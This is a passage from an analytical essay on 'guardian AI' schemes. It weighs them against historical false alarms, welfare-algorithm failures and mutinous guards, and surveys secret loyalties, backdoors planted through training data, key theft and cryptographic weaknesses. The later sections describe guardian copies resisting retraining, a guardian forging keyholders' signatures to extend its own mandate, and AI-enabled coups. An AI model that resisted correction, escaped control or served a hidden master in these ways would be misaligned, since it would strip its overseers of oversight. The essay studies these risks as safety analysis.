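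Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported one American missile launch and then several more. Forden explains that the sun, a satellite and the American missile fields had lined up so that high clouds reflected an unusual amount of sunlight. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had his crew check the equipment and software, and they found no malfunction. But the satellite's visual picture did not confirm a launch, and he reported a false alarm. According to Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment*, he decided in less than five minutes and was largely guessing.

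| Alarm | What the system reported | What stopped a response | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1979 | A mass attack, including over 200 submarine-launched missiles | Radars and satellites showed nothing | Doubts within 1 minute; settled in 6 to 8 |
| June 1980 | 2 missiles, then 200, then 2,020 | Silent sensors and numbers that made no sense | Doubts within minutes; over in 33 |
| September 1983 | One launch, then a handful | No visual confirmation, and an officer who doubted the system | Under 5 minutes for Petrov's judgement |

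### Why nobody fired

Accounts differ on how close these incidents came to war. Hart and Goldwater wrote that the June alarms had not brought the United States close to starting a nuclear war. GAO (1985), the auditing office of Congress, told a committee that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Both judgements can be true, because some reactions, such as starting a bomber's engines, are easy to reverse.

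Petrov's role has probably been exaggerated. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, argues that the Soviet command would very likely have recognised the alarm as false without him. The alert had already gone up the chain automatically, and Petrov could neither order a launch nor prevent one. Soviet procedure also called for waiting until nuclear weapons had exploded on Soviet soil. The leadership could wait because it expected enough missiles to survive for a counterattack. Forden, however, thinks the Soviet Union might have fired if the sunlight had produced hundreds of false launch reports.

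That Soviet rule is a very good protection against false alarms, and it is workable because retaliation still works after the first explosion. A guardian AI mostly can't use the rule because it has to act on a forecast to prevent that explosion.

The other protections were a second source of information and a person who felt free to doubt the first. Petrov doubted the alarm partly because he had learned to expect a real attack to involve far more missiles, and partly because the satellites were new and known to be unreliable. Podvig lists the poor record of Soviet warning equipment among the things that reduced the danger. This is a problem for anyone designing a guardian, because a machine that had been right for fifty years would be much harder to doubt when it was wrong.

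Variety among the people involved also helped. Podvig reports that in the mid-1970s a malfunction sent an order to go on alert to about thirty command centres of the Soviet missile forces. Only one obeyed, and the others recognised the order as a mistake. Thirty copies of one AI might all have responded the same way, whether by recognising the mistake or by obeying.

False alarms were also routine. By Hart and Goldwater's count, American officers held 147 conferences between January 1979 and June 1980 about detections that might have threatened North America, in addition to 3,703 routine ones. Four led to a higher-level conference, including a falling piece of rocket and a real Soviet training launch, but none reached the level that brings in the president. None of the detections was an attack, but someone had to sort through them all.

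The two senators recommended keeping the people who decide whether the country is under attack separate from those who respond. The guardians in most hopeful scenarios do both jobs.

Podvig (2023) warns against taking too much comfort from the presence of human operators. In June 1980, operators had direct sensor data but still gave a lot of weight to random numbers that a faulty chip had put on a screen. He asks the reader to imagine a polished assessment from a sophisticated AI instead. The chip's output was recognizable as nonsense, whereas an AI's mistake may come with a plausible explanation. Calling NORAD would not help either if nobody there knew how the AI had reached its assessment.

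### Robodebt

Nuclear officers found out within the hour that they had been wrong. Australia took more than four years to stop its mistake.

Australia's Robodebt scheme was meant to recover overpaid welfare. Benefits depended on a person's income in each fortnight, but the department took yearly income figures from the tax office and averaged them across the year. Suppose a student earned A$26,000 in half a year of work and legitimately claimed benefits for the other half. Averaging would give her an income of A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those when she earned nothing, so she would appear to have hidden income and to owe money.

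She then had to prove otherwise. JURIST's *Australia Robodebt royal commission hands down findings, recommends referrals for prosecution* (2023) quotes the finding of the royal commission that investigated the scheme that the department did nothing to look into discrepancies before demanding explanations. The commission had no doubt that some people paid money they did not owe because they could not disprove the debt. It also heard that welfare fraud was minuscule, according to a summary released by DFAT, Australia's foreign ministry. The department was therefore using a crude test to look for something rare, and the arithmetic of guardians predicts false alarms under those conditions.

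A Senate committee's report, *Accountability and justice*, estimated that the Australian government had raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people under the Robodebt scheme, and had pursued about 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million. The Prime Minister's statement *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* puts the number of victims at more than 500,000, though it also blames the other party's government. Reuters' *Australia agrees to record $309m payout to victims of illegal debt recovery* (2025) reports that the royal commission found the scheme had caused several suicides.

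The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme records heavy public criticism of the scheme by the end of 2016, but the government continued it until November 2019. Litigation in the Federal Court ended the scheme. In 2020 the government settled a class action and cut all the averaged debts to zero. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* reports that the court approved another A$475 million in compensation on 23 June 2026, more than a decade after the scheme began. Repayments and compensation now total about A$2.4 billion, more than the value of the false debts.

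The ordinary checks mostly failed. Self-Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts* reproduces the commissioner's dismay at officials who colluded to conceal the scheme's lack of a legal basis, and at how little the Ombudsman's office had achieved. Some individual appeals succeeded. Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled in 2017 that averaging alone could not establish a debt. The department did not challenge his rulings in a higher tribunal, which would have published its decision. It also did not change its method, so the system kept making the same mistake about other people even after someone won an appeal.

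### The Dutch benefits affair

The Dutch tax authority pays parents a childcare allowance. For years it treated small errors, such as a missing signature or an unpaid part of a bill, as grounds for reclaiming a whole year's allowance or more. Many families owed tens of thousands of euros as a result. A self-learning model scored applications for risk, and officials checked those with the highest scores. In 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority found that the model had used whether an applicant held Dutch nationality as an indicator, and that this was unlawful and discriminatory.

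The model chose whom to examine, but harsh rules and suspicious officials then caused most of the harm. The affair is therefore a better example of a failed human check than of a machine out of control. The officials who reviewed a flagged family did not know why the model had chosen it, and a high score did little to encourage them to assume the family had made an honest mistake.

In 2017 the National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of 232 families whose allowance the authority had stopped in 2014. It took a persistent lawyer, two members of parliament and several journalists to show how much further the problem went. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee's report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), found that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and the government resigned the next month. Officials estimated early on that about 26,000 parents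 were affected, but the number of recognised victims later passed 40,000.

The committee also criticised the judges. Parents could and did appeal to independent courts, but those appeals were worth much less because the highest administrative court upheld the mistaken all-or-nothing reading of the law until October 2019.

### An AI detector at a university

Robodebt used a simple calculation, but a more recent case involved a tool that analyses language. ABC News reported in October 2025 that Australian Catholic University had recorded nearly 6,000 suspected cases of misconduct in 2024, about 90% of them related to AI. Some of the evidence came from a Turnitin detector that estimates how much of an essay an AI wrote.

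The university said the figures were substantially overstated, but accepted that about a quarter of referrals were dismissed. If the reported total is right, that is around 1,500 cases. Some students waited months with their results on hold, and had to hand over notes and internet search histories to show they had done their own work. The university dropped the detector in March 2025.

Nothing in an essay can settle whether a machine wrote it, so the detector's score could not be checked the way a missile warning can be checked against radar and satellite data. The university said it had dismissed any case in which the score was the only evidence. This sensible rule is much like the one SAC adopted after June 1980, when it told its duty officers to compare NORAD's data with the sensors' data before alerting the crews.

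| Case | Wrongly accused | Time to correction | Who forced it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | About 433,000 people | Over 4 years to stop; over 10 to the last settlement | Federal Court litigation |
| Dutch childcare benefits | More than 40,000 parents recognised | About 5 years from the 2014 cases to the change in case law | A lawyer, members of parliament and journalists |
| University AI detector | Perhaps 1,500 cases, on disputed figures | Months for some students | The university, after students contested the claims |

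### What speed would change

A guardian AI could check a warning against every other sensor before a duty officer had picked up the phone. If it kept its sources separate, this speed would help it catch its own mistakes, and the alarm of June 1980 might have lasted a second. But the same speed leaves people outside the system no time to object. Every correction in this record depended on someone noticing something odd and persuading someone else, which took minutes in a bunker and years in the welfare cases.

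A guardian designed to stop a missile within minutes may respond just as quickly to a weapons laboratory that takes months to build. SAC's duty officers had orders to alert the bombers on any indication of attack, so they alerted them again on 6 June, three days after learning that the equipment was producing false warnings.

### Harms that never happened

People discovered the mistakes in these cases because they could check the claims against facts. No missiles landed, payslips showed what a person had earned, and a student could produce her drafts. There is no such fact to check when a guardian stops a project. If it closes a laboratory because it predicts the laboratory would release a virus in three years, no release will happen whether the prediction was right or wrong.

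When a guardian intervenes to prevent a disaster, it can't observe whether the disaster would have happened otherwise. Researchers who study bail decisions call this the selective labels problem. A judge can see whether a defendant commits another crime after release only if the judge releases that person. Similarly, a guardian that carried out a hundred raids and saw no disasters could honestly report a hundred successes, even if none of its targets had been dangerous.

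Missed threats, by contrast, are visible to everyone. The makers would hear about each one and lower the threshold for action, and they would see almost no evidence for raising it. If the guardian also learned from its own record, and counted each quiet year after a raid as proof that the raid was needed, it would grow steadily more confident and aggressive.

Some evidence can survive a raid, so outside biologists could check the freezers for a weapon afterwards. That would expose the crudest errors, such as the raids on bakeries. It would settle less when a vaccine laboratory and a weapons plant keep the same virus, because the dispute is then about what the owners meant to do. The guardian might also stop a line of research because of what others could do with it in twenty years, and the contents of a freezer probably could not refute that prediction.

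For dangers that people could survive, a guardian could randomly select some of the projects it wanted to stop and let them proceed under close watch. If it allowed 200 and 190 turned out to be harmless, its makers would know that about 95% of its interventions in that class were mistaken, which they couldn't have learned any other way. They couldn't run this test on a suspected plague, so the error rate would remain least certain for the dangers the guardian had most reason to stop.

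### Who would hear an appeal

An owner who protested a raid by Goertzel's AI Nanny would be appealing to the same machine that ordered it. That machine might reconsider honestly, and a fresh copy with a different briefing might do better, but Robodebt suggests that applying the same method to the same question again helps little.

Besides independence, an outside court would need evidence that did not come from the guardian. Otherwise it would be like someone reading NORAD's screen with no radar to check it against. It would also need the power to suspend an intervention and to make the guardian change its general rule, since Carney's rulings helped only the people whose cases he heard. The owner would need to know what the accusation was, but the guardian would have good reason to withhold that, because explaining how it spotted one weapons plant would teach the next builder to hide better.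 Courts that handle secret intelligence face the same problem today and have not found a satisfactory solution.

The guardian must also obey the court's rulings, as Australia's government eventually obeyed its Federal Court. If no one can overpower the guardian, whether it obeys again depends on its values.

### Whether a better judge would make the difference

One can seriously argue that this record is weak evidence against a guardian AI. Robodebt used a calculation that a competent accountant would reject. An AI with good judgement would have asked for the payslips of all 433,000 people in an afternoon. The satellite software of 1983 could not recognise sunlight on clouds, but modern image recognition might well do so. People are not very reliable either. Petrov's reasoning would have failed if the Americans had opened with five missiles, and human officials and judges took part in the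 Dutch failures.

A guardian could plausibly make far fewer errors per decision than any of these institutions, but poor judgement explains only part of what went wrong. Australian officials knew that Robodebt lacked a legal basis and hid it, so a better calculation would not have corrected their misconduct. Even a low error rate would harm many people over enough decisions, and a second AI might well make the same mistakes.

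The claim is at least testable before anyone hands over power. A candidate guardian could spend some years only giving advice. It would record in advance which projects it would stop, while human inspectors made the actual decisions. Outsiders would later compare its list with how the projects turned out. This avoids the jailer's problem for every project that the inspectors let continue. To show that it would wrongly stop fewer than 1 in 10,000 harmless projects, the candidate would have to review about 30,000 of them without marking any to be stopped.

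The testers would also have to slip in dangerous projects that their builders had tried hard to disguise, because a candidate that never objected to anything would pass the first test perfectly. The historical record can't supply these cases. None of the 147 possible threats from 1979 and 1980 was a real attack, so classifying them all correctly wouldn't show whether a candidate could recognise one.

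## The record of guardians that were captured, stolen or divided

The missile-warning crews and welfare offices made their mistakes while serving their governments, but other guardians have turned on their employers. Armed guards are the oldest example, and their motives help show which causes of mutiny would not apply to an AI guardian.

### Guards who turned on their rulers

The Praetorian Guard protected the Roman emperor and was the strongest armed force in the city. In 193 some of its soldiers murdered the emperor Pertinax, and the Guard then sold his throne. Cassius Dio, a senator who was in Rome at the time, describes both events in *Roman History* (1927 translation).

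Pertinax became emperor after conspirators killed Commodus, who had indulged the soldiers. He promised every guardsman 12,000 sesterces. The treasury held only a million, so he sold Commodus's statues, horses and furniture and paid the men in full. But in his first speech to them he said that many things were wrong and that he would put them right with their help. They suspected he meant to abolish their privileges, and he did stop them from plundering.

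Laetus, the Guard's commander, had helped put Pertinax on the throne but turned against him when he did not get what he wanted. Laetus executed a number of soldiers and pretended that the emperor had ordered it. Their comrades feared they would be next, and about 200 of them marched into the palace with drawn swords. Dio thinks the emperor's night guard and cavalry could probably have killed them, but Pertinax went out to reason with them instead. Most of them put their swords away in embarrassment, but then one man stabbed him and the others joined in, ending his reign after 87 days.

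The killers were a small faction of the Guard, which had several thousand men. They succeeded because no fellow soldier stopped them and the palace servants opened the doors for them. A few corrupt copies of a guardian AI could likewise do great damage if the other copies did not intervene. Misconduct among today's AI agents can also spread well beyond the first offender.

Two men then bid for the empire. Sulpicianus, the dead emperor's father-in-law, was inside the Guard's camp, while Didius Julianus, a rich senator, shouted his offers from the gates. Soldiers carried the bids back and forth. When Sulpicianus reached 20,000 sesterces a man, Julianus raised the price by 5,000 in a single bid and warned the soldiers that his rival might avenge Pertinax. The historian Niebuhr did not believe the two men had bid as if at an auction. Perseids' biographical entry *Didius Salvius Julianus* rejects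 his doubts, partly because Dio attended the senate's meeting that night.

Julianus ruled for nine weeks before Septimius Severus, who commanded the legions on the Danube, marched on Rome and overthrew him. Severus executed the ringleaders of the Guard and banished the rest from Italy, according to an introduction to Herodian's *History of the Emperors*.

The Ottoman sultans tried harder than the Romans to create loyal guards. They took boys from Christian families in the Balkans, converted them to Islam, raised them in barracks and made them the sultan's personal slaves. These soldiers, the Janissaries, at first could not marry or follow a trade. The system resembled Plato's plan for his guardians, and for generations it produced disciplined infantry with no obvious outside loyalties.

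But the Janissaries became loyal to their own corps. They gained the right to marry, went into business in Istanbul and enrolled their sons in the corps. They killed one reforming sultan, Osman II, in 1622. In 1807 they helped overthrow another, Selim III, who was building a modern army that would have made them unnecessary. In 1826 Mahmud II turned his new artillery on their barracks and abolished the corps.

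These cases are famous because the guards rebelled, so we can't use them to estimate how often guards rebel. Many have stayed loyal despite heavy losses. In 1527, for example, most of the Pope's Swiss Guards died covering his escape from an army that was sacking Rome.

### What an AI guardian would change

An AI guardian would lack some of the motives behind these mutinies. It has no use for a bonus, so nobody could outbid its employer as Julianus outbid Sulpicianus. It need not be ambitious, unless its training makes it so. It doesn't grow old, so it has no retirement to worry about, and it has no sons to place in the corps. The Janissaries' rules loosened over generations of recruits who had never met the founders, but a new copy of an AI can start with exactly the same training as the first.

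But an AI guardian would still have a monopoly of force. Julianus asked the senate to confirm him as emperor while heavily armed troops surrounded the building and more soldiers stood in the chamber. Dio, a senator who had often accused Julianus in court, attended because staying at home might have looked suspicious. A parliament voting on whether to renew a guardian's mandate would be in a similar position if it feared how the guardian would respond to a refusal.

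The copies of a guardian could also share an interest in keeping their position. Pertinax had paid his guards what he promised, but the hint of reform still alarmed them. If Omohundro is right that almost any capable agent will try to protect its goals, a plan to retrain the guardian would give every copy the same reason to resist at the same time, so they would not need to conspire. The exception is a guardian that truly wants people to be able to correct it, but its makers might not find out whether they had built one until they tried to change it.

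In both Rome and Istanbul, a second army ended the guards' power. Severus already had legions on the Danube, and Mahmud had spent years building up his artillery. A guardian like Goertzel's Nanny would stop anyone from assembling a rival force, so this remedy would no longer be available.

### Capture at the making

A ruler who controls an army still depends on people who may refuse to obey. When Napoleon sent Polish troops to Haiti in 1802 to crush a revolt by former slaves, some of them deserted or joined the other side. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that advanced AI could remove this limit by letting a very small group, or even one person, seize a country without many human helpers. They think this could happen even in an established democracy.

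"AI-Enabled Coups" describes three ways a small group could use AI to seize power. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are openly loyal to him alone and will carry out illegal orders. The head of an AI company could build systems that are secretly loyal to him, such as military robots that pass the army's security tests and later carry out a coup. Or a few insiders could keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it for weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking, gaining power until nobody could stop them.

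A guardian AI would make each of these easier. The plotter with the military robots first has to persuade an army to buy them, while a guardian would already have worldwide authority. It could also be loyal to a group rather than one person, as when the designers of Consensus-1 hid a deal among themselves inside a machine that most governments thought was an arms inspector.

The risk that somebody captures a guardian before launch must also be counted separately, because it occurs once at the start rather than every year. Suppose a guardian's yearly failure rate after launch is 1 in 100,000, which gives it a 99% chance of lasting 1,000 years. If there is also a 5% chance (an illustrative figure) that somebody captured it before launch, the chance that it starts sound and stays sound falls to 94%. Making it more reliable after launch cannot raise that chance above 95%.

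Davidson and his co-authors propose that companies write and enforce rules against using AI to seize power, including rules that bind their own executives. Companies should also audit their systems for hidden loyalties and share their most capable systems with several parties, so that no small group has exclusive access. Governments, they say, should set principles for their own use of advanced AI, supervise the leading projects, and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers.

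The rule against helping anyone seize power is harder to apply to a guardian, which already holds power. Its makers would have to define whose orders are legitimate, and that definition would have to still work during coups, civil wars and disputed elections. Sharing the AI with several parties is also a poor fit if the design depends on a single guardian.

Buying guardians from several suppliers is more promising, and it may work better against hidden loyalties than against honest mistakes. Competing models often make the same mistakes, but a company head who wants to seize power has no reason to make a model loyal to a competitor. If three companies each built a guardian and every raid needed approval from two of the guardians, one dishonest executive would gain little. The protection would fail if the executives conspired, or if one company's AI had helped to build the other two guardians.

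Research published in 2026, including *Homeopathic Learning* and *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, shows that people can plant behaviour in a model through its training data and that such behaviour can escape ordinary testing. It is less clear how far a planted loyalty could reach. *AI Integrity*, a June 2026 report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), distinguishes simple hidden triggers from a "sophisticated" loyalty, in which a model works for its secret master across many situations without being prompted. It judged that models still lacked the awareness, intelligence and agency for this, all of which a guardian would need to do its job, but might gain them in the near future.

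Something like a hidden loyalty has also appeared in a public product. A model from xAI regularly consulted one person's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. According to *A research agenda for secret loyalties*, xAI acknowledged the behaviour and said it was an unintended result of information the model had about its own origins. If so, an AI with information about who made it may come to defer to them without anyone asking it to, and checking the engineers' honesty would not have prevented the behaviour.

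### What would have to stay secret

A guardian that starts out honest still needs protection from theft and tampering. IAPS's *AI Integrity* distinguishes confidentiality, which means keeping secrets, from integrity, which means preventing secret or unauthorised changes. A guardian needs both for as long as it holds power.

| What needs protection | What an attacker could do | Why long periods make it harder |
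|---|---|---|
| Weights | Run an altered copy, or practise deceiving a private one | A single theft is enough, and nobody can take the copy back |
| Signing keys | Send false orders that the guardian accepts as real | Keyholders die and pass on their keys, and mathematicians find new methods |
| Hardware | Build in a hidden way to control or mislead the guardian | Chips wear out, and every replacement is another opportunity |

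Someone who stole the weights would have a private copy of the guardian, though not its robots. He could show the copy a thousand disguises for a weapons plant and build one that it judged harmless. The real guardian would probably make the same mistake, and it would have no record of the failed attempts. Publishing the weights would let honest outsiders look for faults, but it would also give every weapons builder a copy to test disguises on.

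The hardware is difficult to protect because it has to be replaced repeatedly. If chips last ten years, a guardian with a 200-year term will need about twenty complete sets, and somebody has to guard the designs, factories and deliveries for each one. The guardian could supervise this work itself, but then a fault in the guardian could spread to its replacement parts.

Signing keys could let a guardian tell a real order from a forgery. Forged orders played a part in the death of Pertinax, since the soldiers could not check whether he had ordered the executions that Laetus carried out. A digital signature solves this problem with two related numbers, a private key and a public key. The person giving the order keeps the private key secret and uses it to compute a signature for that particular message. Anyone who has the public key can check that the signature is genuine. The method is safe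 only if nobody can work out the private key from the public one, which usually depends on a mathematical problem believed to be too hard to solve in practice, such as splitting a very large number into its prime factors.

A forger can therefore either steal the private key or solve the mathematical problem. Splitting the key among several people makes theft much harder. Suppose a thief has a 10% chance in each 25-year generation of obtaining any one person's key, and the guardian's makers issue new keys to new people at the end of each generation. If one person holds the whole key, the chance of at least one theft in 500 years is 88%. If nine people hold parts of it and any five can issue an order, the thief must rob five of them in the same generation. If the thefts are independent, the chance of this in 500 years is about 2%.

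Keyholders could also lose their parts. If five of the nine did so for good, the other four could no longer correct the guardian. Thefts might not be independent. If there were a 1% chance in each generation that a government would arrest five keyholders at once, the chance within 500 years would be 18%, and choosing more careful keyholders would not help. The nine would need to live in countries unlikely to cooperate against them.

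### When the mathematics fails

Splitting the key does not help if someone solves the mathematical problem behind it. On December 5, 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed.

The two companies said the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public. The weaknesses also do not affect the post-quantum standards, the newer methods that NIST, the American standards agency, chose to withstand quantum computers. The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government and are withholding their methods. They are moving their own systems to the newer standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned.

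The most worrying point for a guardian is that the flaws were there all along. A signature scheme that has survived for thirty years may contain a flaw that nobody has found, or one that somebody has found and kept secret. These two companies chose to tell the government, but a group that wanted to give orders to a guardian would have a strong reason to keep such a flaw secret.

The newer standards may not last for centuries either. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how, in July 2026, the company's researchers used Claude to significantly weaken HAWK before it came into use. Experts had designed this signature scheme to resist future attacks, including those by quantum computers. HAWK is not one of the NIST standards, and no working system was affected.

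A guardian would have to change its signature scheme from time to time. The order to change must carry a signature, and the guardian can check that signature only with the old scheme. If a forger breaks the old scheme first, he can send his own order to change and lock out the real keyholders. Requiring two signatures that depend on different kinds of mathematics would help, because the forger would have to break both. The makers could also require keyholders to appear in person, though that would be slow in an emergency.

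Secrecy is harder to restore than trust in signatures. Arab News' *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount* reports a warning from the US National Security Agency that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to read once they can decrypt it. The agency and two other US government bodies also judged that recent advances in AI do not yet pose an immediate and widespread threat to cryptography. Someone who recorded a guardian's encrypted weights as they travelled between data centres in 2040 could read them if the encryption failed in 2070. A forged signature, by contrast, is useless once the guardian stops accepting the old signature scheme.

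Thieves may not need new mathematics if they can break into the computers that hold the keys. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that two OpenAI models had taken over a simulated company network with strengthened defences in every completed run (Help Net Security, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, 2026). However, the models' safeguards were off, no human or AI team was responding to the attack, and a setup error had given the models a better start than intended.

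A guardian more capable than any thief may be the best defender of its own keys against theft. But if it found a flaw in the signing system before anyone else, it could also forge the keyholders' signatures. It might then produce a properly signed order extending its own mandate, and nobody could prove from the signature alone that the keyholders had never sent it.

### Who controls the makers

Before launch, the organisation that builds a guardian has access to its weights, keys and hardware. Some AI companies have tried to set up checks on themselves, with mixed results.

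OpenAI's board had no duty to increase profits, which was supposed to leave it free to put safety first. In November 2023 it dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying it had lost confidence in him. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* recounts how Microsoft, other investors and OpenAI's staff, who held valuable equity, campaigned for his return. He was back within five days, and two of the three directors who had dismissed him resigned. Unlike the Praetorians, who chose emperors by force without any right to do so, the board had the legal authority to remove Altman but too little support to make the decision last.

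Anthropic set out a different arrangement when it filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026. A Long-Term Benefit Trust holds one special share that lets it elect and remove a majority of the board. The seven co-founders hold another special share through a jointly owned company. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains that the founders' share carries 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters, so public investors can't outvote the founders even if all the investors agree.

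The trust is meant to have five trustees who know about AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the arrangements insulate them from any financial interest in the company. This addresses the financial motive, which was the strongest among OpenAI's investors and staff, but like Plato's ban on property, it does nothing about trustees who are mistaken, badly informed or under pressure from a government.

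The trustees also work at some distance from the AI. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that they can't dismiss the chief executive themselves. They have to act through the directors they choose. If an engineer hid a loyalty in a model, the engineer's colleagues would have to find it and tell the directors before the trust could act. Such a trust is better suited to stopping a company from openly changing its purpose than to catching one dishonest employee.

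A large enough supermajority of stockholders could also amend the trust's powers without the trustees' consent, under the terms described in Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). This was meant to protect stockholders if the trustees behaved badly. The 2026 filing provides for the possibility that the trust's special share will cease to exist, with the stated aim of preserving "long-term flexibility if circumstances change", according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*.

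The company's charter raises the same conflict between security and correctability. If nobody could amend the trust, five badly chosen trustees could do lasting harm, but those who can amend it may remove the safeguard just when it gets in their way. The 2023 terms included a sensible compromise, in which the required supermajority grows over time as the company gains experience and its technology becomes more powerful.

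Even a trust that nobody could amend would depend on the courts to enforce its rights, and a guardian that nobody could overpower could ignore the courts. The trustees would therefore have to find any hidden loyalty in the guardian before the launch, while they could still stop it.

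## Proposals for checking the guardian, and the case for accepting the risk

Anthropic's trustees watch the board and the board watches the chief executive, but presumably somebody should watch the trustees too. Hurwicz discussed this regress in his Nobel lecture. A guard who may be corrupt needs a second guard, who needs a third, and "an infinity of guardians is not usually available". Many societies enforce their rules fairly well even though the regress seems to make enforcement impossible, so Hurwicz looked for ways the regress might end.

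Some rules need no guard. For example, a car park can have a device that slashes the tyres of anyone who leaves by the wrong exit. Other rules hold because of people Hurwicz calls "intervenors", whose own ethics rule out corruption and who have enough power, money or respect to make other guards behave. He thought such people exist but are rare. Self-interest can also make guards behave. In one agency he describes, staff took bribes and passed a share up to their supervisors, until senior judicial officials ran a sting operation that also advanced their own careers. Voters can remove a supervisor who tolerates corrupt guards. Guards can also watch one another in a circle, with guard 2 watching guard 1, guard 3 watching guard 2 and guard 1 watching guard 3.

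Most of these remedies work less well on a guardian AI. Voters need both a reason to remove a bad supervisor and the power to do it, and even with a good reason they could not remove a guardian that nobody can overpower. The circle of guards works if being watched is enough to keep a guard honest, as Hurwicz assumes, but if all three guards agree to split the treasure, nobody outside the circle will notice. A guardian with sound and lasting values would itself be an intervenor, but relying on that means accepting Glaucon's opinion that a guardian needs no guard.

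The lecture also gives a reason to doubt that a treaty between several guardians would enforce itself. Game theorists call an arrangement a Nash equilibrium if no player can gain by being the only one to depart from it, and some people have concluded that such arrangements need no enforcement. Hurwicz replied that this reasoning covers only legal moves. Three AIs might sign a treaty whose drafters had made sure that none of them could profit from breaking it by any move the drafters had considered, but one AI might still profit from a move they had overlooked, such as hiding a copy of itself.

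Most proposals for making a guardian safer fall into four groups. Each makes some of the four assumptions less important but adds one of its own.

| Proposal | Assumptions it relaxes | Assumption it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Several guardians that check one another | Stable values and immunity to capture, for any single guardian | The guardians neither fail together, nor conspire, nor go to war |
| A weaker guardian | Stable values | A weak system can still stop a strong one, and the people who use it are honest |
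| Time limits and reversibility | Stable values over centuries; no mistaken interventions | Something better is ready when the arrangement ends |
| Human authority | All four, as far as people can make repairs | People understand what they oversee and deserve the power themselves |

### Several guardians

Turchin, Denkenberger and Green (2019), in *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*, distinguish measures that make one AI safe from measures that ensure no AI anywhere is dangerous. They sort the worldwide measures mainly by how many advanced AIs would exist. There might be none, because of a ban, or one, which prevents all others. There might also be many, forming a "net" that acts as a police force against any member or newcomer that goes rogue. (In a fourth group of proposals, people merge with AI or control it from within.)

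The net makes drift and capture less dangerous, because a guardian that went wrong would face many others of similar strength. But it gives up the assumption that there are no internal factions, since the guardians can restrain one another only if they can disagree. They must then settle their disagreements without fighting, and each must be willing to act against the others.

The most obvious weakness of a net of AIs is shared faults. Today's models often make the same mistakes, so similar AIs could all miss the same threat. The guardians might also find that they have more in common with one another than with people, as Colossus and its Soviet counterpart did. Turchin and colleagues themselves note that AIs could cooperate so well that they merge into a single dominant AI, which is the outcome the net was meant to prevent.

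A balance of power among guardians also has to survive unequal growth. Suppose ten guardians start with equal computing power. Nine double theirs every year, while the tenth multiplies its own by two and a half. After ten years, the tenth has slightly more than the other nine combined. Preserving the balance would require a limit on growth and a way to enforce it before the fastest-growing guardian became too strong to restrain.

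*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) proposes checks between people, the state, businesses and certain advanced AI systems, which it treats as a fourth kind of actor in society. This classification is a claim about how much power the systems have and doesn't make them persons. The paper maps five kinds of power (economic, epistemic, narrative, authoritative and physical) and borrows the separation of powers and federalism from constitutional law so that each actor can limit the others.

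Separation of powers deals with shared faults better than a net of AIs does. A court, a newspaper and a language model have different weaknesses, so a forged satellite image that fools the model may not fool a reporter who visits the site. But separation of powers works only if no actor is strong enough to ignore the others. A guardian AI would have most of the physical power from the start, and a court that ruled against it could not force it to comply.

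Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues also restrict their proposal to liberal democracies with market economies, because it relies on institutions already experienced in sharing power. A guardian would have to operate in dictatorships too. If a dictator appointed his country's court, newspapers and inspectors, the three would in practice be a single check.

Designers could split the guardian into three systems, with one detecting threats, another deciding what to do and a third controlling the robots. This resembles Hart and Goldwater's advice to separate the people who judge whether an attack is real from those who respond. A captured detector could raise false alarms but could not order a raid. However, the guardian would miss more threats, since any one of the three systems could block a justified intervention.

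### A weaker guardian

A guardian might be safer if it were less intelligent. A narrow AI, which is good at one kind of job, could watch for suspicious chip purchases or unusual electricity use without any general understanding of the world. Its values would be less likely to drift, because it would not reinterpret words like "threat" as it learned more.

A narrow AI could not contain a superintelligence, so it would have to prevent anyone from building one. The best places to watch are probably bottlenecks such as chip factories. Turchin and colleagues counted about 200 of these in the world in 2019, each costing billions of dollars, and they are far easier to watch than eight billion people. However, existing chips may be enough for a dangerous AI, and a system that watches factories would miss a breakthrough that needed few chips.

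Somebody must also give the narrow AI authority over the whole world. In one route that Turchin and colleagues list, a nuclear power uses narrow AI to strengthen its ability to strike first, and unifies the world on that basis. The guardian would then belong to one government from the start, so capture would be part of the plan. They expect that even a United Nations agency, if it were strong enough to do the job, would amount to a world government designed to contain AI.

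A more ambitious idea is to build an AI that is highly intelligent but has no goals. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe a system that only estimates how likely statements are to be true. They call it disinterested because it has no stake in what happens after it answers.

Its training differs from a chatbot's in two main ways. First, the developers label nearly all text as something someone said. The system reads "a company stated that its laboratory is safe" and must work out whether the laboratory is safe. It is supposed to treat a threat or a wish in the text as evidence about the writer, without adopting it. Second, training rewards an answer only for agreeing with the probabilities that a careful reasoner would assign on the same evidence, never for its effects in the world.

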